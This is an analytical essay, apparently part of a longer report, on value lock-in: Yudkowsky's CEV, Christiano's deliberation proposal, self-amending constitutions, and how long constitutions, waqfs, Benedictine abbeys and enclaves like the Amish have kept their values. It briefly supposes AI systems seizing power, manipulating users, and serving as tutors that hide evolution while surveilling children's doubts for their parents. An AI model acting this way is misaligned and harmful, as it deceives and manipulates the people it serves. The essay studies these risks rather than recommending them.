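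For a similar reason, he rejected an AI that gave each individual their own wish. Somebody must first decide how the individuals affect one another, and separate individuals would have no shared way to correct that decision. A collective process could later turn itself into an individual one, but not the other way round.

Coherent extrapolated volition includes everyone alive, but an AI predicts what they would conclude instead of leaving them to reach their own conclusions. In a long reflection, people change their own minds and can see how it happened. A person who disagrees with the AI's prediction can't easily tell whether the AI has made a mistake or has worked out something she hasn't.

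### A procedure already contains values

Yudkowsky admitted, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He would begin with the humans now alive and let them choose whether to include chimpanzees. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps this starting point. It defends the choice as the obvious one for people who disagree to settle on, without claiming that it is ideal. Other beings would count to the extent that living humans care about them, or would care after learning more.

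If a deliberation about values in 1790 had included only voters, enslaved people would have depended entirely on what their owners might come to think. Brain emulation also raises the problem of whom to include. If every copy counts as a person, a firm that makes a thousand copies of an accountant gains a thousand participants overnight. If copies of one person share a single vote, a thousand people who have lived apart for fifty years must share it. Neither rule is neutral, and somebody has to pick one before the deliberation starts.

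Yudkowsky's defence is a test of fairness. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who are cautious enough to worry that they might be wrong. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could advise them to consult what everyone would think after learning more. He believes they would give him the same advice, since each side expects that learning more would show the other its error, and this agreement gives them less to fight over.

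Fixing only the procedure doesn't remove the influence of whoever designs it. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him, because a novel or a bird outside the programmers' window could have effects just as large. But nobody chooses what the bird does, and people who lost out because of a definition would reasonably want to know who chose it.

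Even if only the procedure is fixed, checking its outcome in advance lets present values decide what is allowed. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the future the AI planned and approve or reject it. He then imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A judge with a veto might therefore block moral progress, but without one people would have to trust the design blindly. Yudkowsky left the question of whether a judge was needed to future theory.

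All this counts against any claim that a procedure is neutral, but less against the more modest claim that a procedure fixes fewer values than a moral code does, and that more people share those values.

### How much bad deliberation could cost

Wei Dai, who also criticised the Forethought design, thinks most of the danger lies in the deliberation itself. In the discussion under Christiano's proposal, he guessed that humanity could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value because people reason badly, or because someone talks them into bad ideas that they then ask their AI systems to lock in. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Neither had data, and they disagreed mostly about whether people who have adopted a bad idea eventually drop it.

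Dai pointed out that good habits of argument may have spread because they helped societies win. Many countries adopted the European Enlightenment's standards after being conquered, or to avoid being conquered. People also hold beliefs partly to show that they are clever or loyal, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. In the past, competition sometimes rewarded societies whose standards had drifted in a useful direction. If AI systems shield everybody from competition, a society could drift into nonsense and stay there, much as Hanson fears sheltered cultures will.

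Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check on people's thinking and that losing it is frightening. But he saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be common among people who were rich and secure. He thought many of the scenarios where societies go badly backwards depend on threats of violence or insecure property, which his plan is meant to remove.

Christiano worried more that people would lock in a poor view before they had finished thinking, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. A zealot, for example, might not be allowed to make his own faith unshakeable. Christiano called such restrictions "paternalistic". They limit what people may do with their own minds, but any version of this position would probably require them.

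He estimated that each year of waiting would lose roughly a billionth of the future's value, so a thousand years of debate would lose about a millionth. Even a tiny improvement in the conclusions would justify that loss. But rivals might not wait. Christiano had imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and then conceded that even this might be unrealistic.

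### Who stops people acting in the meantime

Hanson warns that a body able to delay change could also freeze values. His warning applies to the long reflection, which would need a world government strong enough to forbid action. If two hundred countries agree to wait and one launches ships to the nearest stars, the others can't recall them, so somebody must be able to stop the launch. The officials with that power could prolong their rule by announcing that the reflection had not finished.

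Christiano's plan avoids a general pause, but Alice can think in peace only if Bob's systems can't break through her defences. Dividing space peacefully would also need an agreement, which the parties might have to make before they understood what they were dividing. Christiano expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space in any case. If he is right, Hanson's objection applies to any future with such coordination, which makes it a weaker reason to reject the long reflection in particular.

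One precaution would be to separate the body that prevents irreversible acts from the people who deliberate, and give it no say in their conclusions. It could stop the ships without taking a position on slavery. This would make abuse harder, but the body would still have the weapons and would decide in practice what counted as irreversible.

### The amendment clause that amends itself

Suppose the protected procedure is an assembly of 100 members, in which a change to the constitution is valid if and only if at least two-thirds vote for it. Some members think values have become too easy to change and propose raising the requirement to nine-tenths. 70 members vote in favour. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross asked in 1969 how an amendment clause could lawfully amend itself in this way.

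Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out Ross's puzzle as an inference. Applied to the assembly, it runs as follows:

1. A change is valid if and only if at least two-thirds of the members vote for it.
2. At least two-thirds voted for the nine-tenths rule.
3. Therefore the nine-tenths rule is valid, and a change is valid if and only if at least nine-tenths vote for it.

The third line contradicts the first, because a later proposal that got 80 votes would be valid under the first line and invalid under the third. When the premises of a valid inference are consistent, its conclusion can't contradict any of them. So the new rule seems to draw its authority from an argument that doesn't work. Ross compared this to a father who orders his son to stop obeying him. A son who becomes independent because of that order is still obeying, and another order could end his independence.

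The obvious reply is that the two-thirds rule applied before the vote and the nine-tenths rule applies after it. Eugenio Bulygin argued along these lines that the rules belong to two successive constitutions and so never conflict, as Ratti (2019) explains in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*. Ratti answers that this assumes the new rule has replaced the old one, which is the point in dispute. Suber adds that even if the two rules are never in force together, both appear in the inference that is supposed to make the new one law.

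Ross's solution was to put an unwritten rule above the amendment clause. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. This rule stays fixed, which allows the clause to change. Da Silva (2004), in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, objects that Ross gave no reason to choose this rule over any other, such as one that lets citizens resist every successor. He also cites Norbert Hoerster, who imagined islanders living a hundred generations after their first constitution. They might not know the original rule, but that wouldn't matter, because only the amendment clause they accept now counts. Da Silva concludes that changing the clause always breaks legal continuity. On his view, the 70 members have founded a new constitution, however orderly the vote was.

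Lawyers have managed without a solution. Suber counts 47 American states that have amended their own amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes a tangled case in New Mexico, whose constitution allowed only a special convention to change one section of its amending article. In 1964 an ordinary amendment to a different article seemed to alter that section anyway. One attorney general said it had, but his successor disagreed. Both thought the legislature could propose amendments only in odd-numbered years, but in 1970 it proposed eight. The successor doubted that a court would cancel them if the voters approved. Suber infers that law is whatever people accept as law, and that it can contain a contradiction. Barczentewicz's Oxford thesis (2019) likewise treats a legal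 system's ultimate rules as social customs, which can change without any legal procedure.

Acceptance by officials is a fragile basis for something meant to last a million years, and it may not exist if machines enforce the rules. Judges can go along with a nine-tenths rule without ever deciding whether Ross was right, and Hoerster's islanders could forget their first constitution. AI systems that guard a stored rule would still have the first constitution on file, and they need an instruction for handling the 70 votes. If they are told to uphold the two-thirds rule, they may ignore the change. If they are told to uphold Ross's higher rule, they will enforce whatever the assembly adopts, including a rule that gives one member all the votes from then on.

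Suber borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A continuing power can do anything except limit itself, so the next generation always has it. A self-embracing power can also limit itself or give itself up. The two-thirds rule in the example is self-embracing. It takes 67 members to raise the requirement, but afterwards even 89 can't lower it.

A society that wants its values to stay open therefore seems to need a continuing power, under which no majority may take away a later majority's ability to change its mind. The clause establishing this must also be protected from repeal, or members could repeal it first and then raise the requirement. Any mistake in the clause would then be permanent. To avoid this, Yudkowsky let his initial dynamic replace itself completely. This allows the process to correct its designers' errors, but it also means that the first replacement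 might be a fixed moral code. A designer has to choose between risking a permanent mistake in the clause and risking a replacement that fixes values.

### Closing by degrees

Openness could also end without a vote. Finnveden and colleagues describe people who don't want to fix their values but make their society very stable in other ways. Over hundreds of years of reflection, they gradually become more confident and less likely to move far from what they believe. There may be no moment at which lock-in happens. If all of humanity takes part, this could simply be a successful long reflection, but the same thing could happen where only a small group holds power.

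Suppose the chance of a major change in values is 50% in the first century and halves in every century after that. After a thousand years, the chance of another major change ever happening is below 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a society could become locked in even though each generation was only somewhat more settled than its parents.

The first steps towards lock-in might have nothing to do with values. Finnveden and colleagues note that AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that people would live through a great deal of upheaval in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to survive their natural lifespans might have to make society far more stable, perhaps by enforcing international agreements centrally and constantly vetting the most important AI systems. Once those measures were in place, making the stability last many times longer could take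 little extra effort, although other downsides might grow.

From the outside, a society that has settled on good values looks much like one that has stopped questioning its values, because both change their laws less and less. Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire would make every generation vote again, but a population that had lost interest in whether its laws were right would renew a law permitting slavery as readily as a law against it.

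## How well past institutions and closed communities have kept their values

People have tried for thousands of years to preserve values through constitutions, endowments, monasteries and sects. Researchers have measured how long many of these institutions lasted, but it is much harder to measure whether their values lasted. The United States constitution, in force since 1789, originally required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it has forbidden slavery since 1865. A count of constitutional lifespans treats it as one constitution throughout, so its age is poor evidence that American values stayed the same.

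### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitution of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They found 792. They counted a constitution as ended when a state formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. If a state amended it lawfully, they counted it as the same constitution, however much it had changed. By 2006 states had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force.

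Half of all constitutions are no longer in force by age 18, and only 19% remain at 50. About 7% last less than two years. The average lifespan is 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones later found a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America. Lifespans have generally become shorter, falling from an average of 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since then, though Sweden kept one constitution for 165 years before replacing it in 1974. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the median at nineteen years, the age at which Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire. The publisher's description of the book gives nine, but nineteen is much closer to the estimates in the earlier paper.

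Elkins and his co-authors think that constitutions often end because they limit what a ruler can do. Brazil's constitution of 1934 barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced similar limits but removed them by amendment, and their constitutions survived.

Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix values in a text. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's procedures to estimate how easy it was to amend, after allowing for political conditions that make any reform more likely. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder. Bolivia replaced its 1828 constitution after three years, although the text forbade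 any amendment for ten.

A country's values can also outlast its constitution. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaces, so states usually carry over a good deal. The correlation is 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844 but was consistently authoritarian while it wrote them. Chile, by contrast, became a democracy under an amended version of the constitution that Pinochet had commissioned for his dictatorship.

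Some constitutional drafters put a few principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 rules out any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or abolish the federal system. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in about 17% of the world's constitutions adopted before 1945 and in more than half of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. Most of these clauses are therefore too recent to be good evidence about the very long term.

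Germany's clause has lasted 77 years so far, but under Article 146 the Basic Law lapses once the German people freely adopt another constitution. Opinions have also changed a lot while the wording of the unamendable guarantee of human dignity has stayed the same. In 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on sex between men, and in 2017 parliament opened marriage to same-sex couples.

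### Endowments with fixed purposes

An endowment might keep its values better than a state does, because it has a narrow purpose and its own income. The Islamic waqf was probably the largest test of this. A founder permanently dedicated property, such as a row of shops, to support a mosque, school, fountain or inn. The property's sacred status gave it some protection from seizure by rulers, and a caretaker had to follow the founder's deed.

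The economist Timur Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), argues that these fixed terms became a serious handicap. If trade moved to another road, an inn could be left with a steady income and few guests. Its caretaker generally couldn't spend the money on something more useful, or pool it with another waqf's, unless the founder had allowed it. Judges approved some changes and caretakers quietly made others, but Kuran thinks these changes were too limited to keep up with cities' needs. In the nineteenth century, reforming governments took control of many waqfs and gave much of their work to new municipalities.

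Kuran's case is historical and doesn't rest on a sample of lifespans, as the figures for constitutions do. But it suggests a kind of failure that those figures wouldn't show. A waqf could obey its founder for centuries and still fail at what he presumably wanted, which was to help travellers.

American courts can relax a founder's terms, as they did for the Barnes Foundation. Albert Barnes left a collection of paintings in a gallery outside Philadelphia. The legal document that set the foundation's rules required the pictures to stay exactly where they hung when he died, which was in 1951. By the early 2000s the foundation was short of money, and in 2004 a judge allowed it to move the collection into the city. The new gallery, which opened in 2012, reproduces the old rooms and keeps his arrangement of the pictures. Whether this kept his values depends on whether he cared more about the arrangement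 or about where people had to go to see it.

### Benedictine abbeys

Monasteries have lasted much longer than constitutions. In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues traced all 133 Benedictine abbeys that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. By 2008 the average abbey had existed for 604 years. Because the study includes every abbey, it isn't limited to famous survivors, though the order itself happened to last.

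They then made the test stricter. They left out the years before 1000, when a specifically Benedictine way of life had not yet developed. They also counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two foundations, but ignored brief closures. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

| What happened to the foundation | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
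| Still open | 25 | 287 |
| Closed by outside forces, such as the Reformation or secularisation | 79 | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Collapsed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Changed into another kind of body | 11 | 313 |
| Lost control of itself, for example in a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |

Rost and colleagues attribute the 40 closures in the last three rows to agency problems, in which the people running an organisation serve themselves instead of its purpose. They admit that these closures are hard to separate sharply from the others, because an abbey's excessive wealth may have helped to turn politicians against it.

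The 11 foundations that changed form are especially relevant to lock-in. They mostly became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property. An abbey that made this change might keep its buildings and income but would give up a central part of Benedict's way of life. If the study had counted only whether a religious body still occupied the site, these foundations would have looked like successes.

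Abbeys that stayed Benedictine changed too. Monks disagreed about how to divide the day between prayer, reading and work, and property arrangements ranged from sparse common ownership to excessive private wealth. Rost and colleagues argue that Benedictines always came back to the ideals in the Rule, Benedict's short book of instructions for monks living together. They credit careful selection of new monks, long training, elections, and inspections by Benedictines from other abbeys. But they measured how long abbeys lasted, not how closely daily life followed the Rule in each century.

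The Rule also let people restart monasteries that had closed. According to the study's list of abbeys, Hungarian raiders ended the monastery at Metten in Bavaria around 910, and monks re-established it in 1157. It closed in 1803, when the state secularised church property, and reopened in 1840. The written Rule had preserved enough of the founder's intentions for people to revive the community after more than two centuries. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to store values, although both times there were living people who wanted to revive them.

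Fewer people now seem to want to join monasteries. According to the University of Lucerne's *What draws people to a monastery?*, Switzerland's Benedictine communities have only about 200 monks and nuns, half as many as 20 years ago. Nobody is forcing these houses to close, but few young Catholics join them.

### Communities that keep themselves apart

The Shakers, a Christian sect that came to America from England in 1774, have kept celibacy, one of their most demanding values, for about two and a half centuries. This meant they could replace members only by converting adults or raising other people's children. Keeping the rule has nearly ended the community, which had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now has only a handful, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine.

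The Amish, who restrict technology to protect their religious life, have grown by having many children and keeping most of them in the church. *Population Growth*, from the Young Center, a research centre at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, lists 200 Amish church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, a doubling about every 19 years. The Amish population passed 400,000 in 2025, up more than 130% since 2000, according to Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025). Steven Nolt, the centre's director, told the Ohio radio station WYSU (2024) that families have six or seven children on average and that nearly 90% of those children join the church as adults. Other estimates from the centre are slightly lower, at about five children and at least 85%. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* reports that Nolt has also pointed to a case study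 in which retention rose over the past hundred years.

High retention would not sustain a closed community without large families. If each couple has six children and 90% of them stay, an average of 5.4 members replace the two parents, so the community grows despite losing people in every generation. With two children per couple, the average would be 1.8, and the community would halve in fewer than seven generations. Even at 90% retention, the chance that every member of a particular line of descent stays for ten generations is only about 35%.

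Those losses may help keep the church's values stable. A young man who wants a car and a university degree can leave instead of staying to campaign for change. The figures also depend on who counts as Amish. The estimates in Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) include every group that travels by horse and buggy and exclude groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that gives up its buggies is therefore no longer counted, and the remaining population looks as traditional as before.

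Amish rules change over time. Each district has its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules that members review before communion, usually twice a year. Districts have made different decisions about telephones, milk coolers, solar panels and electric bicycles. *The Sacred Triad*, an essay on technology, notes that most Amish avoid the electrical grid but not electricity itself. A generator can run a particular tool without bringing television and the internet into the house. The Amish have therefore changed their rules to protect something they care about more, family and religious life apart from the wider world, and rules fixed in 1900 might have preserved less of it.

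Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing at a similar speed while living in much closer contact with a modern state. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2022) puts their growth at about 4% a year, enough to double their number in 18 years. They now number about 1.45 million, or 14.3% of the population, and 57% of them are under 19, according to The Jerusalem Post. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports the same institute's projection that, if Haredim don't integrate, Israel's national income could be 10% lower and they would make up 40% of those eligible for military service. A successful enclave may therefore find it hard to stay separate as it grows, because a quarter of the country can't leave soldiering and much paid work to its neighbours as easily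 as a small minority can.

Growth doesn't prove that Haredi values have stayed the same. The historian Haym Soloveitchik argued in *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994) that strictly Orthodox Jews of the late twentieth century no longer lived as their grandparents had. The grandparents had absorbed religious practice at home, while the grandchildren learned it from books, often in a stricter form. So a community can also change by following its founding texts more closely. By the definition used here, this change is value drift if the grandparents would have disapproved of it.

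### AI tutors and filters

Closed communities have always had to work hard to keep outside influence away. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2025 that AI could do most of this work. He imagines Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

In this scenario, Shlegeris assumes that the world avoids other disasters, such as AI systems or a small group of people seizing power. He also assumes that governments share out the wealth AI creates, so nobody needs a job, and that there is no central policy on how far AI may help people protect their beliefs, only something like today's tolerance of homeschooling.

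The outside world then becomes much more frightening, and parents have good reason to shield their children from it. AI systems produce media that are extremely good at capturing attention, and AI labour is cheap enough to make it worthwhile to study almost anybody and work out how to manipulate them.

Isolation also becomes easier. Parents now have to vet every book and find a suitable school. An AI could write them thousands of novels that are as gripping as secular ones but reflect their values. An AI tutor could teach calculus superbly without ever mentioning evolution, while another AI read the children's messages and warned their parents of doubts. At present, people who grow up in an enclave often lack the qualifications and contacts they need to do well elsewhere. That disadvantage matters much less if nobody has to work. If people also stop ageing, the same church elders could still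 be in charge a thousand years later.

Shlegeris disagrees with many of his friends, who expect people to abandon false beliefs if they have enough time to think. He argues that most people care more about a belief central to their identity than about the general principle of believing what they would believe if they were wiser. If an AI told a devout Christian that his faith was unfounded, he might switch to another AI.

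Several people who responded to Shlegeris doubted that AI companies would allow this. One pointed out that the companies' published rules for their models require some objectivity. Another respondent thought that rules like OpenAI's would let parents teach their children that the Earth is young, and that this was probably intended. Shlegeris added that people would pay for an AI that respected their beliefs, so keeping such systems off the market would probably require a government ban, which he found conceivable but illiberal.

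Another objection was that nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its users from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would eventually try an honest chatbot, perhaps out of curiosity, and it could gradually persuade them. But parents who rightly fear manipulative chatbots will want an AI to supervise their children's conversations with all chatbots, and that AI could block the honest ones too. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, leaves open whether AI systems that rationalise bad beliefs could outmatch those that offer good ones.

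Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule that would block at least part of the scenario. They agree that developers could train an AI to share a devout traditionalist's values, but think that every AI should be accurate, honest and lawful whatever values it serves. A tutor that followed this rule could not tell children that the Earth is 6,000 years old. It is less clear whether it could leave out evolution at their parents' request, since Kazeev and Phan count strategic omission as dishonest but would tolerate some omissions that the law requires. They also concede that users will switch from an assistant that scolds them to one that doesn't, which is similar to Shlegeris's point about the market.

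Ordinary chatbots today seem more likely to weaken such a community than to strengthen it. *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (Axios, 2026) describes a study in which people thought religion was relevant to answers about grief and loss 59% of the time, but AI models mentioned it only 16% of the time. For questions about ethics, the figures were 45% and 5%. A congregation that wanted AI to support its faith would have to choose or build something different. The study covers models' default answers, so it provides little evidence of what they could do with other instructions.

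The Amish keep 85% to 90% of their children in the community without AI. If AI raised that to 99.9% in a community with two children per couple, the community would take almost 700 generations, perhaps roughly 20,000 years, to halve in size, compared with fewer than seven generations at 90%. This is the most plausible way AI could greatly extend the life of a set of values without a world government, though the community would still depend on the surrounding society to leave it alone.

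### Attitudes that lasted without a keeper

Some attitudes may have persisted for centuries although no institution had the job of preserving them. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in these towns as in towns without such massacres. The towns with massacres also gave more votes to the Nazi party, deported more Jews and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

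If this pattern is real, a hatred survived in particular places for almost six hundred years, through the Reformation and many changes of government. The pattern was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits the idea that outside contact erodes local values. But it is a difference in averages. Most towns with a medieval massacre had no attack in the 1920s, so nobody could have relied on such transmission to preserve a value in a particular town.

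The economist Morgan Kelly questioned the statistics behind such findings in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other in religion, wealth, soil and much else, so a hundred of them may contain far less independent evidence than a hundred scattered towns. Standard tests can then make a coincidence look much less likely than it is. Kelly took 27 studies of historical persistence from leading journals and replaced the main historical variable in each with random numbers, arranged so that nearby places got similar values. In most of the studies, the random numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did.

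Kelly's results mean that a very strong correlation between a medieval map and a modern one may be much weaker evidence of persistence than it appears, unless the researchers have checked for this problem. The results don't prove that attitudes fail to persist. The abbeys are better evidence that values can survive for centuries, because historians can document who lived there and which rule they claimed to follow.

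### From decades to a million years

All these lifespans are much shorter than the ones advocates and critics of lock-in have in mind. If an institution has a constant yearly risk *p* of ending, it has an even chance of lasting *n* years when *p* = 1 − 2^(−1/*n*). A constitution's median life of 19 years implies a yearly risk of about 3.6%. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about 0.00007%, some 50,000 times lower.

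The same method gives the abbeys an average closure risk of about 0.18% a year, because the 150 foundations closed 125 times over a combined life of about 69,400 years. Counting only the 40 closures that Rost and colleagues blame on agency problems, the risk was about 0.06% a year.

| Case | Chance of ending each year |
|---|---|
| Constitution with a median life of 19 years | 3.6% |
| Benedictine abbey, all causes | 0.18% |
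| Benedictine abbey, agency problems only | 0.06% |
| Even chance of lasting 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| Even chance of lasting a million years | 0.00007% |

An abbey that faced only agency problems would have a median life of about 1,200 years. This estimate is rough because it assumes that removing outside threats would leave the other risks unchanged. Such an abbey would still need to be more than 800 times safer to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years.

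Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic, because institutions that survive their early years often become sturdier. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk to constitutions peaks at around ten and thirty-five years but declines with age overall. Even if it kept declining at the pace suggested by their two survival figures, 50% at 18 years and 19% at 50, only about one constitution in two billion would last a thousand years. With a constant risk and a median of 19 years, it would be about one in seven quadrillion.

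These are also estimates of how long institutions last, and an institution's values can change during that time. Nobody has a comparable dataset of how long constitutions or abbeys lasted before their founders would have rejected what they had become.

### Which causes of failure AI would remove

Extrapolating from these figures means assuming that future institutions will fail for the same reasons as past ones. Finnveden and colleagues reject this assumption because their design is meant to remove the threats from foreigners, ageing, new technology and revolt.

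For Finnveden and colleagues, foreign intervention includes more than conquest, which ended the Aztec empire. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. They also cite Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated but adopted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreigners to fight, envy or imitate. Finnveden and colleagues add that world government has been technically possible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence that it won't happen.

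This argument fits the abbeys fairly well. Outside forces caused 79 of the 125 closures, and a dominant institution would have no king or parliament above it to confiscate its property. The argument fits constitutions less well. According to Elkins and colleagues, the main threat to a constitution is the country's own ruler, and he is restrained by the fear that citizens and other powerful people will act together against him. If machines run the army and obey the ruler, he has much less to fear. AI would protect the constitution only if the machines refused his orders when he broke it.

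The evidence is mixed on how much ageing contributes to changes in values. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Sandberg estimates that dictators would gain only four years in power if they didn't age, which suggests that something else usually removes them first. In communities like the Amish, though, the main risk to the group's values comes from new generations, since every child has to decide whether to join. Immortal members or AI staff would remove that decision, and would also solve the recruitment problem of the Shakers and the Swiss Benedictines.

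New technology has changed values by making some of them more advantageous than others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that farming made people more accepting of hierarchy because it brought them together in larger groups. A coalition too strong for any invention to threaten would escape this pressure, but its values could still change for other reasons. An order of monks, for example, can come to favour private property without any rival forcing it to. The instructions that founders left for their waqfs also stopped making sense as the world changed. An army of loyal machines could enforce such instructions for much longer, with results that the founders might have hated.

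Finnveden and colleagues argue that a loyal AI workforce would protect against revolt, because it would not mutiny and could overpower any rebels. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) objects that no mind or political system can be completely unified. It argues that under a single ruling power, the remaining divisions would become internal conflicts, and practical advantage would decide them rather than values.

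The objection relies on what people know about human minds and human politics, and Finnveden and colleagues propose to replace both. But their reply depends on alignment working extremely well, and no past institution can provide evidence about that. The 0.06% yearly risk from agency problems comes from monks who had chosen a religious life and trained for it for years, and other houses inspected their superiors. Machines might be a thousand times more reliable, but nobody has yet built any that people could test for nearly that long.

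A single institution would also lack the protection the Benedictines got from having houses in different countries. Dozens of abbeys closed in 1802 and 1803 when German governments secularised church property, so having many houses did little against a shock that hit them all together. But the order survived elsewhere, and monks could return when politics changed. If a world government's values went wrong, there would be no institution outside it to help correct them.

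## Whether the interpreters of fixed values can be trusted

Even if an institution lasted a million years, other people or machines would have to decide what its founders' written values required in cases the founders never saw.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty of general words in such borderline cases. He argued that no lawmaker can avoid it, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts that will arise, and so nobody has decided in advance what they would want in each. The people who made the park rule wanted peace and quiet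 but had never weighed it against the pleasure of children with an electric toy car, so whoever rules on the toy car has to do that weighing.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than this. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the ban applies. In an essay for the debate's fiftieth anniversary, Frederick Schauer explains that Fuller largely accepted the idea of a penumbra but rejected the idea that language alone could settle the core cases, because he believed that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

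A ban on slavery has the same two weaknesses. The emulated accountant, whose thousand copies start work every morning and disappear every evening, is in the penumbra. A case like Fuller's might be a museum that owns but never runs the stored brain scan of a woman who asked to be kept there. If the scan is a person, the museum owns a person, though the ban's drafters would probably not have objected. In both cases an interpreter must add something to the text, and a founder needs to know how much an interpreter can add before the values become the interpreter's own.

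### Final decisions can still be wrong

Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, preached *The nature of the kingdom, or church, of Christ* before George I on 31 March 1717. He claimed that whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret any written or spoken laws" is the true lawgiver, rather than the people who first wrote or spoke them (quoted in Suber, *Paradox of Self-Amendment*). Lawyers still repeat the claim.

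Hoadly wanted to show that religion should have no such interpreters. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Hoadly, Benjamin*, he held that Christ was the only lawgiver, so nobody else had the right to make laws for Christ's subjects, or to interpret or enforce existing ones, in matters of conscience. Thomas Hobbes had made a related point in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that the lawgiver is whoever keeps a law in force now, regardless of who first made it, so if a conqueror governs a defeated people by their old laws, those laws are now the conqueror's.

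If Hoadly was right, founders who entrust a slavery ban to a permanent court are giving that court the power to legislate about slavery. The theologian William Law replied in *William Law's Defence of Church Principles* that the same argument would abolish the authority of parents, masters and princes, none of whom has absolute authority. This is a fair answer for parents, whom neighbours and courts can restrain, but it is less reassuring about an interpreter whose rulings nobody can overturn.

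Hart's reply to Hoadly deals with that harder case. He imagined players who keep score themselves until they tire of arguing and appoint a scorer, whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer must apply it as well as he can. If he misses a goal, the players can truthfully say he was wrong, although the score stands. Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't make a mistake. A final decision may therefore be wrong, and Hoadly's claim is true only of the second game.

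The distinction fits how people talk about referees and judges. Lenta and Beck note that law and sport both give somebody the last word on the rules, and that both risk error, bias and corruption. These risks would make no sense under scorer's discretion, since a referee can take a bribe to give the wrong decision only if there is a right one.

*Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart thought courts make rules in the penumbra, and denied only that this turns the whole of law into scorer's discretion. He had worked on the question earlier, in an essay he wrote at Harvard in November 1956 that scholars long thought lost. In *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Shaw describes Hart's view of discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule.

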